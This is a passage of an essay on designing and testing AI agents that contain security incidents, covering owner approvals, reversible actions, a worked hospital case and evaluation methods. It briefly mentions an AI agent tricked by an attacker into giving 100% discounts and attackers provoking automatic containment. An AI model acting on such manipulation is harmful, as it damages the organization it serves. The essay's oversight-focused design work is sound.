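| What is normal here | Counts of past decisions | Ask an experienced analyst |
| Informal exceptions and planned tests | Change records and test plans | Ask the user or administrator |
| Which records are wrong | Comparison with current activity | Ask the system owner |
| What a system does and what depends on it | Asset inventory and network logs | Ask the owner and the people who use it |
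| Timing | Calendars of deadlines and launches | Ask the system owner |
| Who owns a system and who may stop it | The owner's advance approval | Phone whoever has the authority now |
| How much disruption leaders will accept | Limits that leaders set in advance | Ask a senior manager |

The agent should normally search the records first, because that takes seconds, and then apply the learned base rate. It should ask a person only if the answer could change what it does.

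The sources also need an order of precedence. A base rate can change the agent's estimate of how likely an alert is to be real, but it should never count as permission to act. Even if analysts have isolated a server ten times, that doesn't mean its owner has agreed to let software do it. Similarly, an employee's explanation can make an alert less worrying, but it can't lift a limit the owner has set.

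None of the three routes can supply facts that nobody knows, and the old remote-access connection at Colonial Pipeline was apparently one of these. Somebody has to find such facts by inspecting the systems.

Secrets are easier to handle. The finance director who was negotiating a takeover could have asked the security team to phone before locking any executive's account that month. The agent needs to know about the exception, but not the reason for it. This only works if the director thinks to ask beforehand.

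### Approvals that an agent can use

In its alert of 30 November, CISA asks organizations to identify system owners and to designate "authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions". This brief advice seems to be about human users, since CISA doesn't mention whether a defender's own agent could be an authorized user.

If staff test a machine by disconnecting it on a quiet afternoon, they may discover that something else depends on it. Such a test would have revealed the network's dependence on the unmonitored switch that took it down. But it won't reveal that a monthly payroll run needs the machine.

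Security companies already collect simple approvals from their customers. Bitdefender's *Pre-approved Actions* lists steps, such as disabling a user, that its staff may take once they find malicious activity. AWS's *Contain* describes three settings for a cloud incident-response service: AWS can ask before each containment (the default), contain what it has confirmed is compromised, or also contain what it strongly suspects is compromised. A setting for one account overrides the setting for the whole organization, so a company could allow containment on strong suspicion for its test systems and require approval for its payment system. But all three settings work the same way at month end as on any other day.

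A hospital's IT manager might tell an analyst to isolate ward computers "if you have to", and trust the analyst to know when that is. An agent needs the limits spelled out. Here is an invented approval for ward workstations:

| What the owner states | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a workstation, or block one outside address on it |
| Conditions | The chance of a real intrusion is at least 10%, and no planned work explains the activity |
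| Duration | 30 minutes, after which the on-call analyst must renew it |
| Exclusions | Don't isolate a machine that exchanges data with patients' equipment unless the nurse in charge agrees. Never isolate more than three workstations at once |
| Whom to tell | The nurse in charge, by phone and immediately, and the IT manager by email |

The first exclusion describes a kind of connection instead of listing machines, because a list would omit any machine whose use nobody had recorded. The limit of three protects the hospital if the agent is badly wrong or somebody deliberately provokes it. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a SANS Institute paper warns that attackers could exploit automatic containment to lock out users.

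An approval should also expire. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table that records what AI agents may do, with one row for each kind of security work. Each row names the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or reverse its actions, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. In a summary for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails, whose owner might withdraw that permission if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. For the hospital, one needless isolation that interrupted care would probably be enough to withdraw permission.

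Many organizations do not yet work this way. Zeltser cites a survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

Someone must also decide who helps write the approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance on software that collects logs and automates responses, suggests involving security staff, engineers, developers, and legal or compliance experts. It warns that the software may mistake normal behavior for an incident and disrupt services, and advises most organizations without an experienced security team against automating responses. The experts it suggests might not know that a ward depends on a particular computer, so the people who use the systems should be involved too.

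### Actions that need less local knowledge

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how far to automate software security, treats reversibility, which it says "converts an error into a cost", as the most important of five criteria. The other four are how severe a mistake would be, how much time is available for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

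A time limit, for example, reduces the need for context. Suppose an agent believes that a machine costs $25 for each hour offline, but the true figure is $20,000 because the machine does something nobody recorded. Isolating it for eight hours would cost $160,000. Automatic release after 30 minutes would limit the loss to $10,000, even though the agent knows no more about the machine.

Isolating a machine for a limited time helps less when the agent already knows how much disruption isolation would cause. A shorter isolation also prevents less damage, so the threshold for acting may hardly change. If nobody has examined the machine by the time the isolation ends, the intruder regains access. The on-call analyst should usually renew the isolation of an ordinary laptop, but if a machine's role is unknown, the default should be to end its isolation and keep monitoring it.

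The agent can also restrict less of what a machine or an account does:

| Instead of | The agent can | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine until someone releases it | Isolate it for 30 minutes | The intruder resumes on release |
| Isolating the whole machine | Block one outside connection | The intruder switches to another address |
| Disabling an account | End its current sessions | The intruder logs in again with the stolen password |

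Red Canary, a security company, recommends blocking the intruder's connection first and then restricting traffic between parts of the network. It also advises letting network staff write the blocking rule without approval from several levels of management. Ending a session is a good choice if the user can log in again within a minute. Forcing a password change at the next login, also on Bitdefender's list, helps only if the real user logs in before the intruder or the login requires something the intruder hasn't stolen.

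*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that can take only reversible actions unless a human approves, and that must attach a script to undo each one. The agent first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network, which should prevent it from isolating the only working DNS server (the machine that translates names into addresses). The copy reflects the network's layout, but it wouldn't necessarily include something like a payroll deadline. The paper also counts ending a user's session as reversible. The user can log in again, but the script can't restore unsaved work.

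Reversible actions work least well on equipment that affects the physical world. If a bedside monitor loses its connection for five minutes, nurses may miss an alarm, and reconnecting the monitor won't help the patient who needed them. An industrial controller that loses contact with its operators may leave a process running when it should stop. Even a short or partial interruption to such equipment needs the agreement of someone who knows what the equipment is doing.

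A partial action can also warn the intruder. CISA's ransomware guidance recommends isolating machines in a coordinated way and communicating by phone, because intruders may be reading the organization's messages. An intruder who notices the response may move to other machines or launch the ransomware early. So before blocking one connection, an agent should check whether other machines show the same signs. If ten do, it may be safer to isolate all ten together, but that requires knowing much more about what depends on them.

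### What vendors offer

Several companies sell responses that they describe as graded. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims.

- Microsoft states that Defender isolated the compromised machine at QNET 128 seconds after the first detection, and that automatic isolation ends after a set time.
- AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, writes for Microsoft that Defender's partial restrictions on critical servers stop attackers from moving through the network without disrupting the business.
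- Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* promotes "surgical containment", which acts on identities and privileges at the workstation instead of cutting the whole machine off.
- Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*, reports that ServiceNow can map an AI agent to the business processes that depend on it. The company would pause an agent that stops producing results, but shut down one that an attacker has tricked into giving 100% discounts. This concerns misbehaving AI agents, not compromised computers, but it raises the same question of what an interruption would stop.

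ServiceNow's approach and the research prototype AgentSOC, with its impact scores, come closest to supplying the business context. But somebody still has to tell the software which processes depend on what.

Microsoft also reports that it isolates devices only at 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a healthy device. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the system leaves alone, or whether the healthy device was a spare laptop or the one running payroll. Customers can exclude a group of devices from automatic containment. Microsoft recommends in its documentation that they do this only for a limited number, but a hospital may have many devices that should be excluded.

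### An alert on a hospital workstation

Here is how an agent might combine the three routes, using the hospital's approval. All the details are invented.

1. **3:12 a.m.** An alert reports that a workstation on a surgical ward has run a script and fetched a file from an unfamiliar outside address.
2. **Look up.** The asset inventory describes a standard ward workstation. The agent finds no planned work or security test that would explain the script, and retrieves the owner's approval.
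3. **Apply what it has learned.** In the past year, analysts closed all 40 alerts of this kind on ward workstations as harmless. But all 40 scripts had contacted one software supplier's update server, and this one contacted a different address. The agent therefore gives the count little weight and estimates a 30% chance of a real intrusion.
4. **Check the exclusions.** The agent searches the network logs as well as the inventory. Six bedside monitors are sending data to the workstation, which the inventory doesn't mention. The agent may not isolate it without the nurse's agreement.
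5. **Take a partial step.** No other machine has contacted the address. At 3:14 the agent blocks it on the workstation for 30 minutes and leaves the monitors' connections alone.
6. **Ask.** The agent phones the nurse in charge, tells her about the block, and asks what would stop if the workstation lost its network connection. She replies that it sounds the monitors' alarms at the desk. Staff could watch the patients in their rooms instead, once a colleague arrives from the next ward. The on-call administrator doesn't know of anyone who started the script.
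7. **Act.** At 3:31 the nurse confirms that her colleague has arrived and agrees to the isolation. The agent isolates the workstation and emails the IT manager.
8. **Correct the record.** The agent drafts a new inventory entry, giving the nurse as its source, and a clinical engineer confirms it in the morning. A search for the same pattern of traffic then finds two more workstations that handle alarms.

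The inventory alone would have led the agent to isolate the workstation at once, since 30% is well above the owner's threshold. The ticket should record that the agent waited because of the alarms. Otherwise, an agent that later learns from the ticket might conclude that this kind of alert isn't urgent.

The design could still fail, for example if the monitors sent data only when an alarm sounded and the logs covered just one quiet night. The agent would then have found no reason to hold back and would have isolated the workstation. The approval therefore requires an immediate phone call to the nurse, who could explain the problem and have the workstation released within minutes. If she refused to allow the isolation, the agent would have to leave the block in place and call in a person, because the intruder might switch to another address.

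### Testing the decisions

A hospital should test whether this works before relying on it on the ward. It can start by replaying past incidents whose outcome it now knows. The agent must see the records as they were at the time. If staff added the bedside monitors to the inventory after an incident, replaying the incident with today's inventory would reveal the answer.

Cases that earlier agents got wrong are especially useful for testing. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, five common designs all missed the same 26 attacks, and a three-agent design escalated 23 of them. However, the researchers had already studied the failures on these same alerts, so new cases would be a fairer test.

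The hospital can then run the agent on live alerts, without letting it act, and compare its choices with those of analysts who haven't seen what it chose. This exposes the agent to ordinary work that nobody thought to put in a test. But it takes a long time to rule out rare mistakes. If the agent chooses containment 300 times and is never found to have done so needlessly, the true rate of needless containment could still be about 1%. The most important servers may have only a few serious alerts in several years, so the hospital will have to construct test cases for them.

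The most direct test of local knowledge is to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Begimher and colleagues did roughly the reverse when they built SIR-Bench. If an original alert had been false, they ran a real attack in the same environment, so the activity changed and the setting stayed the same. For containment, the activity should stay the same while the setting changes:

| Fact that changes | How the decision should change |
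|---|---|
| The workstation no longer receives data from monitors | From a partial block to isolation |
| The payment server's alert comes mid-month, not at month end | From leaving it running to isolating it |
| A planned security test covers a different machine | From leaving the machine alone to containing it |
| The system has a new owner | The agent contacts someone else but makes the same decision |
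| The workstation has a different name | No change |

The last row is necessary because an agent might become more cautious whenever anything in a case changes. Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so the testers should run each version several times and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

Testers can also supply the same fact by different routes. They might list the monitors in the inventory, then mention them only in an old ticket, and then only in a nurse's reply. If the agent responds correctly to the inventory but ignores the nurse, the testers know to fix how it handles replies. In another version, only the nurse knows about the monitors, and the testers check that the agent asks her.

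### Counting mistakes by what they cost

The results should include needless containments, missed containments, and questions to people, because an agent can improve any one of these at the expense of the others. For example, an agent that sends every alert to an analyst will miss nothing but ask many questions. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that clean up after harmful actions on a computer, includes a scoring guide with separate ratings for speed of containment and collateral damage. Without the separate rating for damage, an agent would score well by quickly reinstalling the whole operating system.

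Simple counts can be badly misleading, though. Consider two hypothetical agents that handle the same alerts. Needlessly isolating a laptop costs $200, needlessly isolating the payment server costs $400,000, missing an intrusion on a laptop costs $50,000, and asking a question costs $20 of somebody's time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops isolated needlessly | 30 | 2 |
| Payment servers isolated needlessly | 0 | 1 |
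| Intrusions missed on laptops | 1 | 0 |
| Questions asked | 100 | 10 |
| Total cost | $58,000 | $400,600 |

Agent B's 3 mistakes cost almost seven times as much as Agent A's 31. A benchmark that treats every false alarm as a small nuisance would rank Agent B higher. Harm to patients shouldn't be included in this sum. The hospital can count any breach of a fixed limit separately and refuse to deploy an agent that commits one.

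*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would also require the agent to explain its choice, weighing data security, availability and business continuity, and predicting what would happen if nobody acted. This may help a reviewer find a missing fact. But even a persuasive explanation can't replace testing whether the decision changes when the facts change.

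### Why agreement with analysts is not enough

Analysts who see an agent's verdict may adopt its mistakes, so their decisions can be an unreliable standard for judging the agent, even though a SOC already has thousands of them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured this effect with 167 professional analysts and a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails. Each analyst judged 25 emails. Some saw the agent's verdict and explanation, while a control group worked without the agent.

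The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by changing its verdict on some malicious emails to harmless and adding a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group. An evaluation based on agreement would have counted each of those misses as a success for the agent.

When the planted verdict wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts agreed, which wasn't significantly different from the 48% of the control group who made the same mistake unaided. The analysts seem to have checked "malicious" verdicts more carefully than "harmless" ones. That was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. The malicious emails wrongly labelled harmless also came later in their queue, so tiredness may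 explain some of the difference.

Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent considers harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. That saves a lot of time, but it leaves nobody to catch the attacks the agent misses. For testing, it would be better to have analysts review a sample of those emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

Banstola and colleagues propose a similar check for their university agent, in which independent analysts would redo some of the tickets. The agent would not influence these analysts, but they could still share a mistaken belief about what is normal, or not know what an interruption would stop. On the hospital ward, an analyst and an agent could both have read "standard workstation" in the inventory and agreed to isolate the machine.

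People testing the agent therefore need some answers that don't come from analysts. Penetration testers know which activity was theirs. System owners can judge how much harm an interruption would have done, and investigators can return to a sample of dismissed alerts weeks later, when more evidence may be available. Planted errors, like Bono's, can show whether the people supervising the agent would notice a bad recommendation.

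An agent that does well can start by acting only with a person's approval for each step, and later be allowed to take a few reversible actions alone. Zeltser's summary for SANS treats a significant change to the model as a reason to reconsider that permission, because the agent earned it under the old version. The hospital can rerun its pairs of cases overnight before the new model handles any alerts, and add a pair whenever somebody discovers a fact like the one about the six monitors.
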